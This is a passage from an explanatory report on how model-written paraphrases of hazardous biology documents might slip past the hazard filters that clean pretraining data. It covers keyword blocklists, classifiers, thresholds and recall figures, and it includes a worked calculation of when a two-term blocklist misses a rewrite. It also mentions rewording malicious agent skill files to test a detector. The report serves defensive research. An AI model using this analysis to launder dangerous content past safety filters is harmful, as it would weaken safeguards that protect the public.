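# Language-model rewrites of hazardous documents and the filtering of pretraining data

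## How could a filtered document return as a rewrite?

A language model learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. The text used in the first and longest stage of training is the pretraining corpus, and developers take most of it from the web. The raw text comes from crawls, in which software follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each page. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the public web since 2008, supplies many of these crawls and completes a new one about once a month.

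Before training a model on a web crawl, developers remove spam, repetition and garbled pages. Some also run a hazard filter, which removes documents it scores as carrying dangerous knowledge, such as papers relevant to biological weapons. Developers who filter this way hope that a model cannot easily provide information that was missing from its training data. But language models can restate almost any document in new wording or a new format. The rewrite may keep the dangerous content while sharing few sentences with the original, so a filter built around the original may miss it.

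Many hazard filters contain a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely each document is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and the filter removes 2,000 documents, 900 of them hazardous. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 45%. A lower threshold would catch some of the 100 hazardous documents that the filter missed, but it would also remove more harmless biology papers.

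If 200 reworded hazardous documents are added to the corpus and the same filter catches 120 of them, its recall on those documents is 60%, but its recall over the whole corpus falls only to 85%. These invented figures show why recall measured on originals cannot be used in place of recall measured on rewrites.

Comparing two differently worded texts requires another tool, the embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A model computes embeddings so that texts with similar content have embeddings that lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and is much lower for unrelated texts.

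### From removal to return

When one developer's filter removes a technical review article, it removes only that developer's copy. The article is still on the journal's website, in online repositories and in archives of past crawls, and other developers, who filter differently or not at all, may train on it. A model can then restate the article, either from what it learned in training or because a user pastes in the text and asks for a summary. The output might be a blog post, a set of revision notes or a translation. If someone puts it on a web page, a crawler may save that page, and the next corpus then gains a document with a new address, a new title and little wording in common with the original.

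Once the rewrite appears as a new page, the earlier decision to exclude the original no longer affects it. A source blocklist (a list of web addresses or document fingerprints to exclude) contains the original's address and fingerprint, and the rewrite matches neither. The hazard filter scores the rewrite on its own words, as it would any other page. It may well catch the rewrite, since rewording a text about a dangerous subject does not change the subject.

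"Paraphrase laundering" is a descriptive name for this chain and does not imply intent. Someone could deliberately reword a document because filters remove it, then post the result in the hope that later models will train on it. Far more often, presumably, a publisher turns a research paper into a news item, or a student posts an assistant's summary of the week's reading. The difference matters to a corpus builder because a deliberate reposter can adapt to a filter, while a student who doesn't know the filter exists will pass or fail it by chance. Large-scale evidence exists only for ordinary rewriting. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, attribute the spread of model-written text online largely to economic incentives, not coordinated intent.

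No published study appears to have followed a hazardous document from filtering to its return as a rewrite. For text in general, however, researchers have documented that models rewrite web pages in very large numbers and that the rewrites end up in training corpora.

### Developers who rewrite the web on purpose

The best-documented rewriters are the builders of training corpora, who are short of good text. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that quality filters sometimes discard up to 99% of a crawl. These filters select for clear, informative writing and do not screen for hazard. Rewriting can recover some of the discarded text.

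WRAP, published by Maini and colleagues in 2024, was an early and influential version. A language model paraphrases web pages in a chosen style, such as that of Wikipedia or a list of questions and answers, and the developer trains on both the original and paraphrased pages. Paraphrasing changes the presentation and is supposed to preserve the facts. Others soon adopted the method. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes much the same process, applied to pages sampled from Common Crawl.

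Nguyen and colleagues designed ReWire to recover text that other pipelines throw away. They started with web pages that remained after duplicates were removed and simple rules on length and repetition were applied, but before any quality classifier was applied. A large open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, identified each page's purpose and wrote an improved version, in which it could fill gaps and expand on points. The team used a quality classifier to select the best-scoring 10% of these rewrites and mixed them with the best-scoring 10% of the original pages. For a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the mixture raised average performance on 22 tasks by 2.5 percentage points over the filtered originals alone.

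Nguyen and colleagues found that 18.3% of the selected rewrites had an original that also made the top 10%. The other 81.7% came from lower-quality pages that the usual filter would have discarded, where "lower-quality" means anything outside the top 10%. So documents that a filter had rejected did return to a training corpus in new words, and they made up most of the added material.

The 18.3% figure depends heavily on the two cut-offs. If the quality of an original were unrelated to the quality of its rewrite, about 10% of the selected rewrites would still have had a top-tenth original, so 18.3% is not far above chance. A direct test on 10,000 documents also found a weak link, with a rank correlation of 0.179 between the two scores, where 1 would mean that the originals and the rewrites fell in the same order.

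These figures can't be applied directly to hazardous text. ReWire is meant to raise quality, so a weak link between a page's old and new quality scores is a sign that it worked. A hazard classifier responds to subject matter, which rewriting mostly preserves. Nguyen and colleagues compared embeddings of 1,000 originals with those of their rewrites. The similarity was high on average and generally well above that of randomly paired pages, though lower than for Wikipedia-style paraphrase. The model had mostly paraphrased the pages with similarity above 0.8. When similarity fell below 0.4, the original was often very short or a jumble, such as a product listing, and the model had made up much of the new text. A dense technical paper seems more like the pages that were mostly paraphrased, but the study did not test such papers as a separate group.

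The order of operations still matters. If a developer runs the hazard filter on the crawl before rewriting begins, the hazardous pages it catches never reach the rewriting model. If the filter runs only on the finished corpus, it has to score the rewrites without their originals. A hazardous page that an early filter misses still gets a second version, which may score differently from the first.

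### Rephrased datasets and their sources

Developers now routinely rewrite text in this way, and in large volumes. The chip company NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus involved rephrasing two trillion tokens (the words and word fragments in which developers measure text), according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents a rephrasing method that was one part of preparing a 7-trillion-token corpus for AFM4.5B, a production model from the company Arcee AI. Smaller projects also rewrite text. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the developers of ELMOD, a German-first model meant to run on phones, rewrote about 84 billion tokens of text that scored poorly for educational value into 73 billion tokens in the style of textbooks, children's textbooks and blogs.

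Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting text. They then released FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. Most of the team was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Two of their results are relevant to what rewrites will look like and who can make them.

In one study, researchers trained small models on equal parts rewritten and original pages, and scored them on 12 benchmarks. The average score was 15.3 with pages rewritten as mathematical word problems and 14.8 with pages rewritten as tables, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web corpus and 13.1 for Wikipedia-style paraphrases. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer rewrites whose layout differs most from the source, which are harder to match to the source later.

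Niklaus and colleagues also found that a rewriting model with one billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion (15.3 against 14.8 for the word problems), and they report that their method costs up to 30 times less than earlier ones. Models with one billion parameters run on an ordinary laptop, and large-scale rewriting is now affordable for more than a few laboratories.

Whether anyone can trace a rewrite back to its source page depends on how the publisher packaged the data, which can vary even within a single release. Nguyen and colleagues report that one part of Nemotron-CC places each original document directly before the questions and answers that a model derived from it. Another part, which restates the knowledge in a page in the style of a textbook or encyclopedia, does not include the originals. Niklaus and colleagues published the prompts and generation code for FinePhrase,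 so others can inspect the process, but tracing an individual rewrite requires an identifier for its source page.

Recording each rewrite's source matters because developers change their decisions about which documents are hazardous. If the dataset includes these records, a developer who decides next year to remove a page can delete its rewrites too. Otherwise the developer has to find them by content, without knowing how many there are. A company that downloads a rephrased dataset without source records also has no simple way to apply its own source blocklist. Keeping the records should take little work, since whoever generates a rewrite already has the source.

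### How much of the web do models write?

There is no such record of rewrites that strangers post on the open web. Existing measurements cover model-written text in general, and they differ mainly in what they count.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how many web pages contain text that a model generated or edited. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages, in all languages, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained such text (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4%), counting all pages, old and new, with at least 500 characters of main text. That share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

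Nobody can directly observe who wrote a web page, so the estimate depends on detectors, programs that look for statistical traces of machine writing. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimated the rate of false alarms from the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models, so practically every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They estimated the rate of misses from collections of text whose origin was known, in which Open Pangram detected about 72% of fully model-written English texts but only 36% of non-English ones.

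The interval of 22.9 to 24.4% probably understates the real uncertainty. It accounts for uncertainty about those error rates within one statistical model, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. The second detector, Binoculars, was hardly better than chance on ordinary web pages, so the result depends heavily on Open Pangram. The estimated miss rate outside English comes from a single test collection of texts by 2023 models. The two detectors also tend to miss the same texts, which the team says biases the estimate downward.

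A second study used the same detector and got a much lower number. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. Pew didn't correct for AI-written pages that the detector missed, but that explains little of the gap, because with a 72% catch rate and 1% false alarms, 10% would become about 13%. Pew's cut-off for flagging a page may explain more. It flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and a stricter cut-off misses more AI writing. Pew also scored the whole body text of each page, while Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text and dropped short pages. The true share for English could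 lie anywhere between the two figures. It is more certain that both are rising steeply than that either level is right.

Estimates for new pages are higher than those for a whole crawl, because a crawl contains decades of older writing. In the Pew sample, 35% of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. However, only 10 to 15% of pages have a date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues also estimated that roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive by the month in which the Archive first saved them, then ran a commercial detector from Pangram on the longest paragraph of each English page.

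The figure is higher still for articles alone. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl and classed 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated. The share had been flat for about a year. Each detector wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, and the average miss rate was also under 2%. But Graphite measured misses on articles that models had written from a 100-word summary, filling in the rest of the detail themselves. A close restatement of a full document is harder to detect, as is a machine draft that a person has reworked, and Graphite did not test how well the detectors handle human-edited drafts. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), a news report on the study, notes that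 many articles no longer have a purely human or purely machine author.

Model-written text is also spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, models had generated or edited text on 29.5% of .com pages but only around 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The least-linked 99% of domains, which include small businesses, local groups and personal sites, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth since the end of 2021. Rewrites of technical documents might be distributed differently, but if they follow the general trend, they will appear mostly on minor sites that a blocklist of known sources would miss.

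None of these percentages measures the rate of hazardous rewrites. A detector estimates whether a model helped write a text, not whether the text restates an existing document or whether a hazard filter would have removed that document. Nobody has measured those two further shares, but even tiny ones could matter because a crawl is so large. An average Common Crawl snapshot holds about 1.6 billion pages long enough to count, so 24% is about 380 million pages. If, for example, one in a million of those restated a removed document, the snapshot would contain about 380 such rewrites.

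## How does a hazard filter decide which documents to remove?

A hazard filter can catch a rewrite only if the rewrite keeps whatever the filter tests for. Some filters test for exact wording, such as a listed technical term. Others test for the overall mix of words in a document. The filters that take the most compute use a language model to judge meaning. A rewrite always changes the wording and often changes the mix of words, but a hazardous rewrite keeps most of the meaning.

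Two published filters together cover this range. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology and ran it on about 410 million web documents. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compared several classifiers for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

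Both teams used WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that stands in for weapons-relevant knowledge without being directly dangerous. Its makers also sorted biology papers into a set of 24,453 on these stand-in topics (the proxy papers) and a set of 66,360 on general biology. Strictly speaking, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* detects text that resembles the proxy papers.

### Matching a list of terms

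The first stage of that filter searches each document for terms on a keyword blocklist and, if it finds them, removes the document or sends it on for closer checking. To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B and kept other proxy papers back for testing. The model extracted scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text, then checked in a second pass that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The final list has 6,178 terms.

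To exclude words that are common in all biology, the team also required that at least 40% of a term's occurrences in the labelled papers be in proxy papers. They chose this threshold by trying several values on a validation set. The collection has about three times as many general papers as proxy papers, so a term equally common in both would have about a quarter of its occurrences in proxy papers. A term that just reaches 40% is roughly twice as common in a proxy paper as in a general one. The requirement is fairly loose, and a published sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "memory b cells" alongside much narrower terms.

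A language model chose the terms based on their meaning, but software applies the list by searching each document for the exact strings. The sample contains the British spelling "in situ hybridisation", and a plain search would match the American spelling only if the list included it too. Many technical names have no everyday equivalent, so a faithful rewrite will probably keep them. A version for general readers may drop more of them, since the model chose terms that rarely appear in general text.

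A document with two or more listed terms goes to the second stage, and every other document stays in the corpus without further checks. (One sentence in the paper implies more than two terms, but the rest of the paper and EleutherAI's blog summary, *Deep Ignorance*, give the threshold as two or more.) The rule doesn't adjust for length, so a long review article has many more chances to contain two of the 6,178 terms than a 200-word summary of the same article.

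### What the 98% recall figure covers

On a test set built from the labelled papers, the blocklist had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. With web documents added, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%. This recall is high for a list of words, but the make-up of the test sets limits what the figures can show.

The team had asked a model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. The first test set must have included these rewrites as well as the papers, because the reported percentages don't otherwise fit the published document counts. The rewrites would then make up three-quarters of the proxy documents, and the blocklist would have caught more than 97% of them even if every proxy document it missed was a rewrite. The same arithmetic implies that it flagged just over half of the harmless documents, most of them about general biology. So the blocklist comes close to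 being a test for technical biology of any kind.

The added web documents can't show how many hazardous web pages the blocklist misses. Llama 3.3 70B had labelled these documents, but the team took them from pages the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist therefore caught all of them, which explains the slight rise in recall. Hazardous pages with fewer than two listed terms could not have entered the test set, so the 98% applies only to research papers and model-written versions of them.

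The blocklist's precision on the open web may be well below 44%. Llama labelled about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents as proxy material. If that sample is typical, about eight of every nine web documents that the blocklist flags are harmless.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) misattributes the 44% precision and 98% recall to the "hazardous biology classifier" of O'Brien and colleagues. In the original table, these figures are for the blocklist. The mistake matters for rewrites because readers could take 98% to be the recall of a system that responds to meaning. The original paper gives the classifier's training settings and threshold but no corresponding recall figure.

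### A blocklist tuned to 230 documents

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, fitted a blocklist even more closely to a labelled set. They wanted to see how removing discussion of AI, especially of AI behaving badly, would affect a model's behaviour. They wrote the list by hand and labelled 529 documents to test it. They aimed to catch all 230 of those that showed AI or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data.

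Some terms, such as "HAL 9000" or the name of an AI company, flag a document on their own. More general terms work only in combination. For example, "robot" flags a document if a word such as "dangerous" or "kills" also appears anywhere in the text. The list flagged 9.30% of the data for the main stage of training and 7.88% for a later stage. One flagged podcast excerpt is mostly an advertisement for a networking course, followed by a remark about conflict with a rival intelligent species.

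The 100% recall does not estimate recall on other text, because the team tuned the list to reach that figure on the same documents. Even a perfect score on 230 new documents would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 1.3%. Tice and colleagues accepted many false alarms to keep the experiment clean, and they consider the method probably unsuitable for production models. O'Brien and colleagues followed better practice by keeping their test papers separate, but those papers came from the same collection as the ones used to build the list. In both cases the list reflects how a particular set of authors wrote about the subject.

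### Scoring text with a classifier

The second stage in *Deep Ignorance* is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them proxy material, and included rewritten papers so that it would recognise formats other than the research article. ModernBERT takes in at most 8,192 tokens, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and scores each one. It removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, even if the rest is harmless.

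This stage depends much more on meaning than the blocklist does. ModernBERT processes words in context, so two passages that describe the same thing in different words can both score highly. But it learns from examples, without a definition of hazard, so it uses whatever best separates the hazardous examples from the rest, which may include vocabulary or the style of a research paper.

The classifier scores only documents that the blocklist has flagged, which limits how much it helps with rewrites. It can prevent the removal of harmless documents, but it cannot catch hazardous ones that the blocklist missed. A rewrite with only one listed term stays in the corpus, even if its content is hazardous. The blocklist runs first because looking up strings takes very little computation, and more than 90% of documents go no further. Running this two-stage filter over all the training data added less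 than 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

Of the study's two main filtered models, only one used the classifier, and only in the final phase of training. For the other model, the team removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase, where the text was of higher quality. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed in the final phase to 4.96%. That phase covered 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, and the blocklist was the only hazard filter for the other 500 billion. In additional experiments, the team tested the two-stage filter throughout training.

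### Anthropic's five methods

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in the table below, some in more than one version. The last column is an interpretation of how each method works, because they did not test the methods on reworded documents.

| Method | How it scores a document | What the score mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, gives a score | Meaning, as learned from the examples |
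| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks the text against written rules about harmful content | Meaning, as the rules define it |
| Holdout loss | Two language models predict the text, one of them specialised in hazardous material, and the method compares their success | Meaning and phrasing together |
| fastText | A very simple classifier combines learned values for the word pairs in the text | Vocabulary and local word order |
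| Named entities | Software finds listed names and measures their density in the text | Exact wording |

Holdout loss compares how well an ordinary model and a model specialised on hazardous text predict the document, word by word. If the specialised model does much better, the document probably resembles the hazardous text. Unusual wording makes prediction harder for both models, so the comparison should cancel out some of its effect, though perhaps not all of it.

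The named-entity method also differs from the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* in that it measures how densely the listed names occur. A short summary therefore does not score lower simply for being short, but a rewrite that adds a lot of explanation around the same names will score lower than the original.

Chen and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. The best prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. They did not score the named-entity list, which they designed to catch only some kinds of harm. An F1 of 0.94 can correspond to any recall from about 89% to 100%, depending on precision, so it can't be compared directly with the blocklist's 98%.

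The test documents also differed. Anthropic's team had no labelled documents, so they generated both halves of the test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions for the harmless half, and a version of the model without the usual safety training answered WMDP questions for the harmful half. The F1 scores therefore measure how well the classifiers sort model-written answers to exam questions, which may be easier than sorting real web pages.

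The prompted classifier had the higher score, but running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. Chen and colleagues therefore scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier, which uses a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and has an F1 score only 0.02 lower. When they added the prompted classifier as a second step, models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although filtering was meant to make them do worse. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the synthetic test set. Adding the named-entity list did not consistently help either, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents with those names.

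The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of content they wanted to remove. This is useful evidence about the classifier's precision, but it can't show how many hazardous documents the classifier missed.

### The choice of threshold

A classifier's recall depends on the threshold as well as on the model. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final training phase. With a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed only 2.02% of them. If the scores were true probabilities, the lower threshold would remove a document for containing a passage with just over a 1% chance of being proxy material. Chen and colleagues highlighted a threshold of 0.939, at which they saw no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The two papers' thresholds don't show which filter is more lenient, because each classifier's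 scores have their own scale.

*DETER* (2026), which uses medical text as a harmless substitute for hazardous text, shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. At the threshold with the best F1 score, its classifier would leave 15% of medical documents in the corpus. A filter can therefore have a high F1 score and still miss a share of documents that would be worrying for weapons-related text. The team instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had taken out 20% of all tokens. This raised recall on test documents from 85% to 99%, with a precision of 45%.

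Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also used medicine as their substitute. They found that even a weak classifier can filter effectively if the developer lowers the threshold and trains with enough computing power, though the model then loses more harmless knowledge. A low threshold should also help catch rewritten documents, provided they reach the classifier. If rewording lowers a document's score from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 will miss it, but one with a threshold of 0.0105 will still remove it.

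Rathi and Radford also tried filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, the hazardous tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. With models of 521 million parameters, token filtering suppressed medical knowledge as well as document filtering did and preserved more knowledge of related biology. Token filtering could suit a news item or a set of student notes in which only a few sentences restate a removed paper, although the study did not test reworded text.

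### Source blocklists

Unlike all of these methods, a source blocklist does not depend on a document's content. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the characters in a file, and with the usual kind, changing one letter produces a completely different code.

A list of blocked web addresses misses a rewrite posted at a new address, unless the list blocks the whole site. Better tuning would not help, because the list has no score and no threshold to lower. A corpus builder can add the rewrite's address to the list, but only after finding the rewrite by some other method.

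Source blocklists are still useful for other purposes. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European Union rules, the company consults a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which domains to exclude. Its measures against illegal content may also include matching files against known fingerprints, alongside keyword rules and classifiers. Blocklists suit pirate sites, and fingerprint matching suits exact copies of known files. The summary does not connect either method with weapons-related text.

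Developers of biological models can sometimes filter by category instead. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, also leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Sequence databases usually record each sequence's source organism, so developers can filter by that label. Web pages have no comparable label for hazard, so a text filter has to work from the words.

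### What AI companies disclose

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies use at least basic data filtering as part of their safety work. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements about this filtering and found that no developer gave precise details of what it had filtered, what method it had used, how much it had removed or how it had checked the result.

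System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, had not become more specific by September 2026. OpenAI wrote in its card for GPT-5.6 that it used "safety classifiers" to reduce harmful or sensitive content in training data, and gave sexual material involving minors as an example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one sentence on filtering, which names personal information as the only target. OpenAI may still use the classifiers, since its European disclosure for the same model refers to "safety filtering" of public datasets, including Common Crawl, but the disclosure gives no amounts or recall figures.

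Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is equally brief. It lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's filtering methods without stating what the classifiers look for. Neither the card nor the experiment by Chen and colleagues establishes that Anthropic uses the same filter for the models it sells. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether weapons-related text in these companies' training data went through a word list, a classifier or no hazard filter.

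## How much recall does a filter lose when a document is reworded?

No published study appears to have run a hazard filter on hazardous documents and then on rewrites of the same documents, so nobody knows how much recall a filter loses when they are reworded. The closest evidence comes from a blocklist test on a mix of original and rewritten papers, and from tests of classifiers for other kinds of harmful text, run before and after the text was reworded.

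A direct test of a hazard filter would not be hard to design. It could follow the plan of *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which examines whether a model can still identify a writer's native language after another model has rewritten the text. Three models did the rewriting, and no model classified its own rewrites. The study gives precision and recall for each language before and after rewriting. Testers of a hazard filter would also have to check that each rewrite still contains the hazardous content. If a summary leaves that content out, the filter is right to keep it, and counting the summary as a miss would exaggerate the loss of recall.

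### Papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles

The labelled proxy material for the *Deep Ignorance* filter was almost all research papers, so O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten versions to the classifier's training data. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, to turn each paper into a lecture transcript, an exam and an article.

The team rewrote the 15,231 proxy papers in the training set into 45,801 examples, and a sample of general biology papers into another 18,575. They kept all versions of a paper in the same data split, so the classifier could not be trained on the lecture version of a paper and then tested on the original.

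The published blocklist recall of 98.0% appears to cover 2,444 test papers and 7,338 rewrites of them together. Even if every document the blocklist missed was a rewrite, its recall was only 2.6 percentage points lower on the rewrites than on the papers. If some of the missed documents were papers, the gap was smaller, and the blocklist may even have done better on the rewrites.

This is the closest thing to a measured result for hazardous text, and it is encouraging. The team drew the blocklist's terms from the original papers alone, so the list was not built from the rewriting model's vocabulary. But one small model wrote all the rewrites, in three formats that tend to keep technical detail. Exam questions about a virology paper, for instance, have to name their subjects. A short news item or a page for patients could lose many more of the listed terms, and the test included nothing written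 specifically for patients.

### How many listed terms survive?

A simple calculation shows when the blocklist is likely to miss a rewrite. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two listed terms. Suppose a document holds k different listed terms, and each one survives rewording with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is (1 − p)^k, and the chance that exactly one survives is kp(1 − p)^(k−1). The blocklist flags the rewrite in all other cases, so the probability that it does so is

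1 − (1 − p)^k − kp(1 − p)^(k−1).

The table gives this probability for several values of k and p.

| Listed terms in the original (k) | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 25% | 49% | 81% |
| 3 | 22% | 50% | 78% | 97% |
| 5 | 47% | 81% | 97% | over 99% |
| 8 | 74% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

In this model, the blocklist catches more rewrites when the original document contains more listed terms. When half the terms survive, it catches 96% of rewrites of a document with eight terms, but only 50% for a document with three. A full research paper probably contains far more than eight. The documents at risk of being missed after rewording are those the blocklist only just caught originally, such as short web pages with two or three listed terms.

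The calculation also shows why the 98% recall on the mixed test set is a poor guide to recall on such pages. Recall would be 98% if documents had nine listed terms and half survived rewording, but also if they had 27 and only a fifth survived. In the second case, the filter would have about a 10% chance of catching a rewrite of a page with three terms.

Two studies give a rough idea of p. *LLM-BT-Terms* (2025) had language models translate medical text from English into Chinese or Portuguese and back. Between 95% and 100% of the technical terms, including drug names and the names of clinical scales, came back unchanged. The only reported mismatch was the verb "potentiate", which returned from Chinese as "exacerbate". The sample was only about 15 terms. Translation is also supposed to be faithful, so this result is close to the best case.

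*Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) points to a lower figure. It examined rare runs of words that could be traced to a single source document, in collections that included court cases. After a small model rewrote the full text, between 49% and 70% of these runs still led back to the original. The overall meaning hardly changed, with cosine similarities of 0.97 or more between the two versions. Changing any one word breaks a run, so single technical terms may well survive more often.

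Technical terms often have no everyday equivalent. They also tend to recur throughout a paper, and a string search needs to find each one only once. Even if the model replaces most mentions of a virus with "the pathogen", the search will still match a single remaining mention of its name.

The assumption that terms survive independently of each other is harder to defend. Whether a term survives depends largely on the intended reader, and that affects every term in the document. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026) describes a task in which models find difficult terms in medical text and decide how to replace each one. A model working this way would remove many listed terms from the same document. Shortening also removes terms together, since a summary that drops the methods section drops all the terms that appeared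 only there.

Suppose that half of all rewrites are for specialists and keep each term with probability 0.9, while the other half are for general readers and keep each term with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.5. For documents with eight terms, the blocklist would catch nearly all of the specialist rewrites but only 19% of the general ones, or 59% overall, compared with 96% if terms survived independently. With three terms, the overall figure stays at 50%. Correlation therefore reduces recall most for documents that seemed likely to be caught because they contained many terms.

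Some rewrites for general readers will have lost the hazardous detail along with the vocabulary, so it matters less if the filter misses them. The calculation also leaves out terms that a rewrite adds, for example when the model spells out an abbreviation or replaces one listed term with another. It can help identify which documents are vulnerable, but it can't give the filter's recall on any real corpus.

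### What a classifier learns from one model's rewrites

Training on rewrites should help a classifier recognise proxy material in formats other than the research paper, but it can also teach the classifier to rely on the rewriting model's style. In the training data that O'Brien and colleagues describe, 71% of the documents rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B were proxy material, compared with 21% of the expert-labelled originals, so the model's style was a clue to the label. A classifier that relied on it would score well on further rewrites by the same model and less well on rewrites by a different one.

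Whether this happened is unknown, because the team published no recall figure for the classifier on any kind of document. Even a test on held-out rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B could not rule it out. It would show only that the classifier recognises new papers restated by the same model with the same prompts, not how it handles a blog post written by a 2026 model.

Models differ enough in style for this to be a concern. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal. They trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, allowing each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts by mistake. When detectors were tested on rewrites by the same version they were trained on, they caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites.

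Detectors trained only on a vendor's earlier model versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites by a new version in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were GPT-5, with 26.6% of rewrites caught, and Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta, with 3.8%. The more the vocabulary of two versions differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

A hazard classifier is very unlikely to fail that badly, because it can use a document's subject, which every competent rewriting model preserves. The detectors in this study could use only style, since each rewrite had the same subject as its original. The finding therefore applies only to the part of a hazard score that depends on style, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

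Using several models to write the training examples may be only a partial remedy. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a single detector on rewrites by all 23 versions. Its median miss rate across versions was only 2.8%, but it missed about a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### Other classifiers, before and after rewording

Researchers have tested several classifiers for other kinds of unwanted text on both original texts and model rewrites. The losses range from very small to potentially serious, depending on the task and on how each study counts a failure.

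*SkillScreen* (2026) reports the smallest loss. It tests a system that looks for malicious "skills", which are files of instructions that AI agents load. GPT-5.4 mini reworded every sentence in 200 malicious files, and recall changed by at most one percentage point in each of four trained versions of the classifier. But the rewrites left all code, commands, file paths and web addresses unchanged, so the classifier could still use much of what made the files malicious. A close rewrite of a biology paper similarly keeps the names of organisms, genes and materials. A popular article about the same paper keeps fewer of them, so the result applies less well to it.

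*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) compared 17 classifiers on true and false claims about COVID-19, before and after three models paraphrased the claims. Recall fell for every classifier and every paraphrasing model, by 0.8 to 6.8 points. The table shows five of the classifiers, from language models to simple methods that count words.

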